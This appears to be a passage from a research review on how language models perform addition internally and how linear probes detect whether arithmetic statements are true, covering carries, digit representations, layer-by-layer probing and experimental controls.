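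Other evidence suggests that arithmetic is closer to recall. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated the weights of OLMo-2 7B into components that matter for all kinds of text and components that matter for only a few texts. Removing the second group sharply reduced the model's ability to recite passages from its training data. It also consistently hurt arithmetic and factual recall, while logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text held up. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised parts of the weights whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. On this evidence, factual recall also relies on specialised weights, but the two could still be different processes.

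Language models may also process small sums differently from large ones. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann converted the hidden state of GPT-NeoX-20B into a next-token prediction after every layer. The model normally makes this prediction only after its last layer. For sums up to 99, the correct result began to emerge at layer 26 and was the top prediction by layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it emerged around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in layer 44, the last. The researchers suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums.

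That is possible, but the model got 21% of the larger sums wrong, compared with 3% of the small ones, and the averages include those errors, so some of the delay may reflect wrong answers. Also, most of the small sums don't add two single-digit numbers. Such pairs make up about 2% of all pairs with a total of 99 or less.

### Is 6 + 9 memorised or computed?

The usual way to tell memory from calculation is to try new cases, where a procedure still works but a memorised table has no entry. This test isn't available for single-digit sums such as 6 + 9, because a large training corpus will contain all 100 of them. A complete table and a perfect procedure would also give the same 100 answers.

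A procedure can include a table of memorised answers. A child who adds long numbers in columns still has to know what 6 + 9 is. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a small model, trained only on addition, that follows an algorithm with a lookup step. To find one digit of an answer, its attention heads collect three pieces of information about the current column and the carries from the columns to its right. These can take 2, 3 and 10 values respectively, which makes 60 combinations, and the MLP has memorised the correct digit for each.

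For multiplication, Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, describe models that first learn shortcuts from a few input tokens to part of the answer, and later add shortcuts that need more tokens. In their view, the models never learn the multiplication algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues also place their results between the two extremes, because each neuron has memorised a simple rule but the answer comes from combining these rules. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) compares a model's direct answers to mental arithmetic, where the answer to a simple sum can come to mind without conscious steps. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't explain what happens before the answer appears.

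Models may also recall a sum differently from a fact such as where Paris is. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which accompanies software for training models on invented facts, uses single-digit addition partly because of earlier work by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023). They traced how models bring operands together and produce a result, and found that this pathway was at least partly different from the one for recalling facts.

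Switching off neurons could help show whether a model stores single-digit sums separately or uses a broader rule. If switching off a few neurons made the model fail on 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 but not on 7 + 8 or 5 + 9, the model would have something like a table entry for 6 + 9. If it made the model fail on many sums with results from 10 to 19, the model would be relying on a broader rule. A mixture seems likely, because common sums could have their own neurons in addition to the general ones.

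Single-digit statements can still be useful even if we don't know whether a model recalls a result such as 15 or computes it from rules. In either case, the model doesn't have to pass a carry to another column, and it must still compare the result with the stated answer. However, a successful probe on these statements is not evidence of recall.

The more serious problem is that "6 + 9 = 15" must be far more common in a model's training text than "6 + 9 = 16". This makes a success harder to interpret, even though it makes a failure more informative, because the model may only be separating common strings from rare ones. Swapping answers between equations doesn't fix this, since each false equation is still a rare string.

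### Too few sums to constrain a probe

There are also few single-digit sums. (The counts and ranges below are direct calculations, not published results.) There are 100 ordered sums, or 55 if order doesn't matter (10 doubles, such as 4 + 4, and 45 pairs of different digits). Using each ordered sum once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one gives a balanced set of 200 statements. Nineteen of the 100 sums contain a zero, and a model could answer those by copying the other operand. Excluding them leaves 162 statements.

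A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 weights to fit to these 200 statements. Write y = +1 for a true statement and y = −1 for a false one. A perfect fit only requires weights w that satisfy

w·h₁ = y₁, w·h₂ = y₂, ..., w·h₂₀₀ = y₂₀₀

Fitting a linear probe to 200 labeled statements means solving 200 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no hidden state is an exact weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for each of the 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) ways to label the statements true or false. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore not evidence that the hidden states represent truth.

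The 200 hidden states may not be independent. If they contained only separate copies of the two operands and the stated answer, each would be a sum of three vectors from a set of at most 39, with 10 for each operand and 19 for the answers 0 to 18. The probe could then fit far fewer labelings. But models also mix their inputs, and even a small component specific to each combination of numbers is enough to make the hidden states independent.

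When a researcher splits the statements into training and test sets, both orders of a sum, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, must go in the same set, with all their true and false answers. "3 + 5 = 8" and "5 + 3 = 8" express the same fact, and a neuron that responds to the result responds to both, so a probe that has memorised one in training can get the other right in the test. If the false statements come from swapping answers between two sums, both orders of both sums must stay together. For example, the four statements made from 3 + 4 and 2 + 6 belong with the four made from 4 + 3 and 6 + 2.

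Holding out 30% of the 55 sums leaves only about 60 test statements. On a set that size, a probe with no information would have an AUROC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 19 out of 20 tests, compared with 0.43 to 0.57 for the 300 test equations of Poulis and colleagues. The true range for the smaller set is wider, because the two orders of a sum aren't independent evidence. Researchers can use the data better by rotating the split so that every sum is in the test set once, but neither this nor adding more wrong answers for each sum creates new sums.

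Another remedy is to give the probe fewer weights by reducing each hidden state, without using the labels, to the 50 directions along which the 200 states vary most. The chance that a linear probe could then perfectly fit 200 random labels is less than one in a trillion. A perfect fit to the real labels would no longer be automatic, but it could still come from familiar strings or another surface difference.

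## What multi-digit statements test

A *multi-digit statement* has at least one operand with two or more digits. "482913 + 375648 = 858561" is true, and changing the last digit of the answer to 2 makes it false. Probably neither equation appeared in any model's training data, so a probe can't separate them by how common each string is, which was the main worry about "6 + 9 = 15" and "6 + 9 = 16". If a hidden state contains the correct result, the model must have calculated it somehow, because it had no memorized answer to recall.

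Two-digit numbers are too short for this argument. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched for test sums in about 2.6 million public records from the later stages of training Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Dalton found 76 of 98 two-digit sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none of 98 six-digit sums. The search didn't cover text from the first and largest stage of training, so the true overlap may be higher. It can't be much higher for six-digit sums, because there are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and writing out each sum once would take more than 6 trillion tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer.

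Levy and Geva use a similar argument against memorisation. Llama 3 8B gets about half of its answers right when it adds seven two-digit numbers. There are about 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any training text could contain.

Rarity only rules out recall of the whole equation, though. A model may still recall parts of it, such as 3 + 8 = 11 in the last column of the six-digit sum above, and may combine them in a way very different from the method taught in schools.

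### How one model adds 36 and 59

Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, found two separate paths for addition. As Baeumel and colleagues summarise it, one path estimates the rough size of the result and the other produces its last digit. The account is in terms of *features*, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text. For 36 + 59, it goes roughly like this:

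1. On the first path, features for the approximate sizes of 36 and 59 activate a feature for sums of about 92.
2. On the second path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings. This feature makes every answer ending in 5 more likely.
3. Near the end of the network, the two paths combine. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and the model writes 95.

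When researchers suppressed the features for the approximate sizes of the operands, the estimate of the sum weakened but the last-digit path was unaffected. When they suppressed the feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Both results support the idea that the paths are separate.

To add 36 and 59 on paper, a person would write down the 5 of 15, carry the 1 and add it to 3 and 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems not to need an explicit carry, because its estimate of the whole sum already includes it. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum, 95. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by exactly 10. Llama 3 8B makes many errors of this kind, as an earlier section described, but nobody has shown that it makes them for this reason.

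The second path looks very much like recall of a single-digit sum, so the model may still look up 6 + 9 as part of the computation even when the full equation is new to it. The features also resemble the heuristic neurons of Llama 3 8B.

### Digits on a circle

For a model to add two numbers, its hidden states have to represent them in some form. One possibility is a separate code for each decimal digit. Levy and Geva tested this with probes that place a digit t of a number written in base b on a circle:

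circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart on the circle, so 2 is at 72° and 7 is directly opposite at 252°. The probe is a matrix P with two rows that maps a hidden state h to a point on a plane. Training makes Ph as close as possible to the correct digit's point on the circle, and the angle of Ph then gives the digit.

The base-10 probes read every digit correctly for over 90% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases serve as a control. If the hidden states contained a number's value in a form that suited any base, probes should also be able to read its digits in base 7 or base 9, but in those bases they got all the digits right for at most 8% of numbers. Only base 5 came close to base 10, with 67% in Llama 3 8B and 72% in Mistral 7B.

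Errors in comparing numbers support the same conclusion. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. Llama was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% that differed in the tens digit and 8% that differed in the hundreds digit. A model that compared overall sizes should make many more errors on pairs like 121 and 122 than on pairs like 121 and 221.

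They also changed the hidden states to see whether the model uses the digit code. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, flipped the hidden state of the number to the opposite side of one digit's circle. Flipping the tens digit should turn the 7 into a 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the code clearly matters. But the success rate is low enough that the model may also use other codes.

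Levy and Geva suggest that a separate code for each digit could be useful because it tolerates noise. If a model stored 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error would turn it into 121. A 1% error in each digit's code would leave all three digits unchanged.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose something different. As Baeumel and colleagues describe it, models represent numbers as generalised helices and add them with a "Clock" algorithm. A number a has one coordinate that grows with its size and a pair of coordinates for each of several periods T:

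a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

As a increases, the point moves steadily along one axis while going round a circle for each period, which traces out a helix. Adding numbers on each circle means adding their angles, as with the hands of a clock. With a period of 10, each step of 1 is 36°, so 36 is at 216° after three full turns, and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. With a period of 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95.

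The main evidence for this account is that a model can still add fairly well when its number representations keep only these coordinates. Base 10 probes and helices have a lot in common, even though they sound like rival theories. The circle with period 10 is the same as the circle for the units digit, since a number's position on it depends only on its last digit.

The tens digit is where they differ. In a digit code, the numbers from 30 to 39 all share one point on the tens circle. On a circle with period 100, they spread out from 108° to 140.4°, and 40 follows at 144°. A probe for the tens digit could succeed on either. If it rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, every number ends up within 16.2° of the point for its tens digit, while the border with the next digit is 18° away. The flip experiment doesn't separate the codes either. Half a turn on the period-100 circle adds 50, which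 takes 75 to 25 and therefore 375 to 325, just as a flip of the tens digit does. (These comparisons follow from the formulas and are not published results.)

A more informative test would compare 30, 39 and 40. A pure digit code would place 39 with 30 on the tens circle, while a code with a period of 100 would place it next to 40. Models probably use several codes at once. Besides the features for approximate size, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which a few repeating periods can't describe.

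### From operands to result, layer by layer

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find the layers at which different kinds of information become readable. Yan applied the probes to the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 123 + 456 =", just before the model writes its answer. The model answered 97% of sums of one- to six-digit numbers correctly.

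| Information | When it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Whether the first number is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second | nearly 100% accuracy by layer 14, for four-digit numbers |
| Whether a given column produces a carry | rises from layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| Which of ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, is the sum | rises sharply around layer 16, nearly 100% from layer 19 |
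| Each digit of a three-digit sum | high and stable after layer 28 |
| The correct sum as the top prediction | first at layers 23 to 31, most often layer 30 |

The last row comes from early predictions at each layer, as in the earlier experiment on GPT-NeoX-20B. Yan interprets the order as four stages, in which the model recognises the structure of the problem, computes carries and sums, represents the digits of the result and prepares the output.

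The middle stages are less distinct than the table suggests. A probe that identifies a sum from 500 to 509 only needs the last digit, because the first two digits never change. It succeeds by layer 19, whereas the probes for single digits level off about nine layers later. The gap may come from the narrower range of sums rather than a separate stage of processing.

A linear probe's success at detecting carries in the hidden state is also weaker evidence of calculation than it seems. Suppose the hidden state contains only separate copies of the two units digits, a and b. A linear probe can add them and detect every carry by checking whether a + b exceeds 9.5, so the addition happens in the probe rather than in the model. In higher columns, the same method works with the last two or three digits of each operand.

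A linear probe can't compute the last digit of the result from separate copies of the operands, for the same reason that it can't use separate copies to distinguish swapped answers. The sums 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 end in 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 end in 5, but the probe's scores for each pair add up to the same total whatever its weights. If a linear probe reads the last digit of arbitrary sums almost perfectly, the model must have already combined the operands in the activations given to the probe.

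The timing in Llama 3 8B fits this explanation. Baeumel and colleagues traced the operands through the base version of the model and found that attention brings them to the last token at layers 15 and 16, which is about where carries become readable. Yan's carry probes may therefore have detected the operands arriving, and the later digit probes are better evidence that the model has added them.

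### Why the first digit can depend on the last

Carries are the reason that long sums are more than a row of short ones. Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. In column i, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits and cᵢ the carry that comes in, with c₀ = 0. The school method then computes

Tᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

writes down the last digit of Tᵢ, and passes on a carry of 1 if Tᵢ is 10 or more. Here are two sums that differ in one digit:

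| Column | 445 + 525 | 445 + 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | 5 + 5 = 10, write 0, carry 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9, write 9 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 |
| Thousands | nothing | write 1 |
| Result | 970 | 1000 |

The carry stops in the tens column in the first sum but passes through every column in the second. If 555 becomes 554, there is no carry and the result is 999, so changing the last digit of one operand by one changes every digit of the answer. A person working from right to left has no trouble with this, but a language model writes from left to right and has to determine the first digit before it writes the last.

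According to *The Lookahead Limitation*, models that write one digit at a time only partly solve this problem, because they look just one column ahead. Let t be the sum of the two digits in that column. If t is 8 or less, the column can't produce a carry, and if t is 10 or more, it must. If t is 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, so the model has to guess. Looking one column ahead is enough to get the hundreds digit of 445 + 525, where t is 6, but not of 445 + 555 or 445 + 554, where t is 9.

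The paper tested the rule on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with five sets of 100 sums. All the operands had three digits, and only the pattern of carries varied.

| Carry pattern | Example | Sum of the tens digits | Is one column enough for the first digit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | yes |
| From units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | yes |
| From tens to hundreds only | 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | yes |
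| Chain from units to hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | no |
| No carry, but tens digits add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | no |

Both models struggled with the first digit in the last two sets and did well in the other three. They have trouble when they can't tell from the next column whether a carry is coming. Carrying itself doesn't explain the difficulty, because the last set involves no carries.

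The exact rule, that a model guesses when two digits add up to 9, fits the results less well. The paper calculates that a model following this rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% and a little above Mistral's 94.6% on plain prompts. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to 9, so the model should be right only about 95% of the time. To reach 97.1%, Gemma must have got at least 71% of those pairs right, which is better than chance, while Mistral could have reached its score by guessing.

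Baeumel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. Just before the model writes the hundreds digit of a sum, a large share of the neurons in its late layers respond to the hundreds column. Another group responds to the tens column in a few layers but is mostly absent from later ones. They found no group for the units column, and a model without one would be unlikely to detect a carry that starts there.

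They also tested in Llama 3 8B whether a digit's neurons pass on its carry. When the model was about to answer 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with those neurons' activity on 347 + 415 = 762. Because 7 + 5 = 12, the answer should become 572 if the neurons handle only the units digit, and 582 if they also handle the carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. A similar replacement in the tens column also changed the digit without passing on the carry. The model's correct answers show that it does handle carries, so it must do so mostly outside these groups of neurons.

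Judging a complete statement is easier for a model than answering a question, because all the digits are available by the full stop and the model could in principle check the columns in any order. The false statement "246 + 155 = 301." gives the answer someone would get by forgetting the carry into the hundreds column. Such errors are a harder test than random wrong answers, since the units and tens digits are correct and the hundreds digit looks right to anyone who doesn't track the carries. A model that would itself have written 301 would plausibly also miss the error, but experiments on generated answers don't settle that.

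### Carries as a matter of degree

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model represents a carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down, whereas the school method treats a carry as a whole number. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2.

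Researchers recorded the last layer's hidden state as the model wrote a digit in the middle of the answer, then reduced these states to a two-dimensional map. The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write. Each cluster contained three strips, one for each possible carry, so a 3 that came from column digits adding up to 3 was in a different place from a 3 that needed a carry of 1. Wrong answers mostly lay in the sparse areas between clusters or strips.

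The quantity that organises the map is the *carry potential*, written Φ. To find it for a column, take the sum of the digits in each column to the right, divide the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add up the results:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + ...

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. On the map, states with a Φ of about 0.9 were closer to the strip for the next carry than states with a Φ of about 0.1.

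Wen and colleagues propose that the model works with a noisy estimate of Φ. If so, errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two, which is the pattern they observed. The risk of error could change sharply with Φ, for example if the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Sum | Φ for the hundreds column | Correct carry | Chance of the correct carry | One-column rule |
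|---|---|---|---|---|
| 445 + 525 = 970 | 0.70 | 0 | 99.9% | certain |
| 445 + 550 = 995 | 0.95 | 0 | 69% | guess |
| 445 + 554 = 999 | 0.99 | 0 | 54% | guess |
| 445 + 555 = 1000 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% | guess |

Both accounts predict trouble with the same sums, so the five sets in *The Lookahead Limitation* can't be used to decide between them. Sums like 445 + 550 could, because the one-column rule makes it as hard as 445 + 554, while the noisy estimate makes it noticeably easier. Gemma-7B does better than chance on ambiguous sums, as it would with a noisy estimate. However, the accounts are based on different models and tasks, and a two-dimensional map of the last layer can distort distances. A noisy estimate of size would fit well with the first path of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to get the carry right by approximating the whole sum.

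### Reading a carry and changing it

Dalton's carry probes did far worse than Yan's. Dalton trained linear probes on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a checkpoint from partway through its later training and the finished model. The table gives accuracy at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all 32 layers. The baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

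| What the probe reads | Baseline | Earlier version | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry out of a column | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Digit of the result | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

A linear probe can recover the carries from the hidden state with some accuracy, but not the digits of the result. This would be expected if the hidden state contained rough copies of the operands but not their sum, since the probe can compute a carry from such copies but not the last digit.

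Two differences in method could explain why Dalton's results are so much weaker than Yan's. Dalton's prompts asked the model to reason step by step, so its next output was the start of an explanation, which didn't require the result yet. Yan's prompts required the answer immediately. Dalton also fit thousands of weights using at most 192 training problems for each version, and fewer for the higher columns. Low scores under these conditions are weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the digits.

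Dalton went on to test whether changing the supposed carry would change the answer. The test problems were ones in which switching a carry on or off should alter one digit of the result and leave the rest alone. Three methods failed:

- Moving the hidden state along the probe's carry direction had no more effect than moving it the same distance in random directions.
- Swapping a part of the hidden state that a training procedure had selected for this purpose gave the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases for the finished model and 1.6% for the earlier version.
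- Patching the eight tokens just before the model worked out the column, at layer 27, never gave the predicted answer in 64 cases.

Dalton points out that the model could still represent carries despite these failures. The representation could be spread over more tokens or layers, or it could be nonlinear, so that a linear direction misses it. If carries are part of a continuous estimate, as Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B, a method that looks for an on-off switch might well fail. For now, the evidence that models contain information about carries is much stronger than the evidence about how they use it.

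### What else changes as numbers get longer

Suppose a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on two-digit statements and 0.70 on six-digit ones. The model may check long sums less well, but the two sets also differ in at least four other ways that could explain the gap.

Longer numbers can take more tokens, so information has to pass through more positions to reach the full stop. A six-digit number takes six tokens in Gemma 2 and two in Llama 3. In Llama 3, a researcher can vary the length from one to three digits, or from four to six, without changing the number of tokens per operand. Baeumel and colleagues used only numbers up to 520, each of which is a single token in GPT-NeoX-20B, so extra tokens can't explain why the correct result emerged later for large sums in their experiment.

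Separating the digits with a symbol would make all models split numbers into digits the same way, but it can also lower accuracy. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of each operand, the accuracy of the finished Olmo model fell from 86% to 56%. Asking it to write the answer from right to left, which should make carrying easier, reduced its accuracy to 57%. Each condition used different sums, but the unfamiliar format probably caused most of these losses.

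**Carries.** Longer sums tend to have more carries, which makes the effects of length and carrying hard to separate. Adding two random two-digit numbers produces about one carry on average, compared with two for four-digit numbers and three for six-digit numbers. About 24% of two-digit sums have no carry, compared with only 2% of six-digit sums. These figures were calculated for operands without leading zeros. Baeumel and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments on digit neurons by using only sums without carries. Dalton balanced the number of carries at each length. *The Lookahead Limitation* varied the number of carries while keeping the length at three digits.

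The kind of carry chain matters as well as the number of carries. Dalton's models were most accurate (97% to 100%) on sums in which a carry passed through every column, and least accurate (66% to 74%) on sums whose digits looked likely to produce a long chain but didn't. Mistral and Gemma had trouble with chains, but Dalton's sums may have been easier because they included 9999 + 1, which a model can easily recognise, and because the 128 sums at each length contained only 98 different ones. A set of chains should therefore use varied, ordinary-looking numbers such as 246 and 155.

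**Rarity.** Long numbers are used because they are rare, but rarity may also make them harder. Levy and Geva cite earlier work in which GPT-J 6B was more accurate on arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in its training data. A search of the training data, like Dalton's, can measure part of this. Dalton also rewrote each sum as others with the same result and the same pattern of carries. For example, 445 + 525 can become 435 + 535, which also equals 970 and carries only from the units. If a model does much better on the original than on its rewrites, it has probably memorised the original. No control can make two-digit sums rare, so the difference in rarity between them and longer sums can't be removed completely.

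The three versions of Olmo that Dalton tested got 98% to nearly 100% of two-digit sums right, but only 60% to 73% of six-digit sums. A probe may therefore fail on six-digit statements only because the model can't do the addition, so researchers should at least report accuracy for each length and each pattern of carries. They can also restrict the comparison to sums the model solves, as Dalton did when moving hidden states along the carry direction. The remaining six-digit sums will be easier than average, so this control works best when carries are also balanced.

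In a false answer, an error of up to 10 is large if the correct answer is 52 but tiny if it is 858561, where it almost always leaves the first three digits correct. When answers differ in length, a fixed range of errors therefore produces errors that differ in both relative size and position in the answer. One solution is to change one digit at a time and report results for each position separately. A probe that detects a wrong units digit in long sums but misses a wrong hundreds digit may only have found the last-digit shortcut. If it also rejects "246 + 155 = 301" and accepts "246 + 155 = 401", and does the same for many other sums with chains of carries, the model has probably taken the carries into account.

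## At which layer the truth of an equation becomes readable

The experiments on digits and carries stop at the equals sign, so they do not show at which layer a model represents a finished equation as true or false. To find that layer, Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models. The probes read the hidden state at the last token, first for factual statements and then for equations with one, two or three operations.

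| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers in each hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.1 billion | 26 | 2,304 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 28 | 3,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9 billion | 42 | 3,584 |

### Early for facts, late for equations

Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its early layers separate true from false sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." True and false equations with one operation separate much later in the network. The probe's AUROC on them is only about 0.65 at layer 12 but keeps rising through the later layers, and by layer 25 the true and false equations form two fairly distinct clusters along the truth direction.

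The choice of layer can therefore determine the conclusion. Bürger and colleagues based their analysis of factual sentences on layer 12. Someone who used the same layer for equations would conclude that the model barely represents their truth. The middle layers are too early for equations in Llama 3.1 8B, but a researcher might choose them because the truth probes in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) were most accurate there for every model and dataset tested.

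Even the AUROC of 0.65 at layer 12 may not reflect any calculation by the model. As an earlier section described, the stated answer alone gives some evidence of truth in this kind of dataset, because true products are usually even and false quotients are sometimes negative. A probe that used only the operation and the stated answer could score even products above odd ones, favour very small positive quotients, reject quotients of zero or less, and score all sums and differences the same. If the four operations are equally common, its AUROC would be about 0.62, a figure calculated from the recipe rather than taken from a published result. A test set of 300 equations is too small to distinguish 0.62 from 0.65.

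Research on how these models calculate also suggests that layer 12 is too early. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, stripped down Llama-3-8B to find out how little communication between tokens it needs for a sum like A + B + C. They did this in three steps:

1. Up to layer 14, they replaced each token's hidden state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The token for 42 could still carry information about 42 and about the format, but not about the other operands.
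2. In layers 15 and 16, they let the last token attend to all the others, while the others could attend only to themselves and to the marker at the start of the text.
3. From layer 17 on, they cut the last token off from the operands too.

The stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model could solve. Delaying the exchange by one more layer caused performance to collapse. In the full model, the correct answer was among the top three predictions from about layer 24.

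If the full stop of a written equation works the same way, it has no information about the operands before layer 15, and the model must still calculate the result and compare it with the stated answer. Alternatively, the model may calculate the result at the equals sign and pass it to the full stop in a later layer. Either way, a truth direction would appear between layers 15 and 25 or later, which is roughly where it does appear. The evidence comes from different prompts and the base version of an earlier Llama, so the match in timing is only suggestive.

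The gap between facts and equations is also a little smaller than it looks, because probes on early layers rank factual sentences with "not" the wrong way round. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false sentences lay along a direction that works with or without "not", and how much lay along one that reverses when "not" is added. The reversing direction dominates in the early layers. At layer 12 each direction accounts for about a third of the difference, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more. A direction that tracks truth with or without "not" therefore appears around the middle of the network for facts, compared with the last third for equations.

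Researchers sometimes choose a layer without training any probes, by comparing the distance between the two groups with the spread inside them:

R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

μ_true and μ_false are the average hidden states of the true and false statements, μ is the overall average, and ‖·‖² is the squared difference averaged over all entries of the vector. For example, if the vector has a single entry that averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a variance of 4 within each group, R is (1 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.25. Poulis and colleagues found that R peaks at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer is best for all of them.

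R is also a rough guide to where a probe will succeed. Suppose one of a layer's 4,096 entries is always +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while each of the others has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to truth. A linear probe could in principle be perfect there, but R would be about 0.0002. Training a probe at every layer avoids this problem but takes more compute.

### One, two and three operations

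All three sets of equations draw their operands from 1 to 99, including the longest equations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Two numbers drawn uniformly from that range are both single digits only 0.8% of the time, although the share is higher among divisions. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about statements with only single-digit operands. It varies the number of operations in an equation but does not deliberately vary the length of the operands.

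Truth becomes much harder to read as operations are added. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, the clusters of true and false equations overlap for two operations and more so for three. A probe trained on one-operation equations does well on new ones, worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Training on harder examples doesn't help much, since a probe trained on two operations reaches an AUROC of only about 0.65 on three.

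Poor transfer doesn't imply poor separation. A probe trained on equations with one operation could fail on those with two simply because the model represents the truth of longer equations along another direction, in which case a new probe trained on the longer equations would succeed. The overlapping clouds suggest that a new direction isn't enough, because Poulis and colleagues plotted them along directions learned for these longer equations.

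Some caution is needed, however, because researchers must estimate a probe's direction from 700 equations, and a faint direction is harder to estimate than a strong one. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, and a researcher estimates the truth direction by subtracting the average false state from the average true one.

| Distance between true and false averages | AUROC along the ideal direction | AUROC along the direction found from 700 equations |
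|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

In the second row, a direction that would separate the equations quite well looks nearly useless. Training on 7,000 equations would raise its score from 0.62 to 0.77. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the loss should be smaller, but a weak score on two or three operations could still understate what the model represents. Equations are easy to generate, so a larger training set could test this.

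The three sets differ in more than the number of operations. An equation with three operations has four operands and usually brackets, so the text is longer and information has to reach the full stop from more places.

Some of the answers are also much larger, as in "(37 × 52) × 64 = 123136". As with long operands, a rough estimate cannot catch an error of at most 10 in answers this large.

The last-digit shortcut also works less often on longer equations, because it fails for division. For example, 32 and 52 end in the same digit, but 32/4 is 8 and 52/4 is 13. If a program picks each of the four operations equally often, 25% of one-operation equations contain a division, compared with 44% of those with two operations and 58% of those with three. A model that mostly checks last digits would do worse on longer equations for that reason alone, and it would need more steps to check the last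 digit even where the shortcut works.

### When the prompt asks for a verdict

In the experiments so far, the model processes only an equation. Poulis and colleagues repeated them with a question before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The simplest question was "Is the following correct?" In other versions, they asked whether the statement was true or false, or whether the model could evaluate it.

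The truth direction for equations appeared in later layers with a question than without one. The question had the same effect on the harder factual sentences, which involve counting, but hardly affected simple facts.

Adding a question also changed the direction itself. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two directions, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions learned with and without a question had low similarity, while those learned with different questions were very similar. Chance differences between training runs can't easily explain this, because they should also have lowered the similarity between directions learned with different questions.

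Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on bare equations and tested it on equations with the question "Is the following correct?" Its AUROC dropped sharply at the layers where truth first becomes readable in bare equations. The drop was smaller in later layers, once the truth direction for equations with the question had also appeared.

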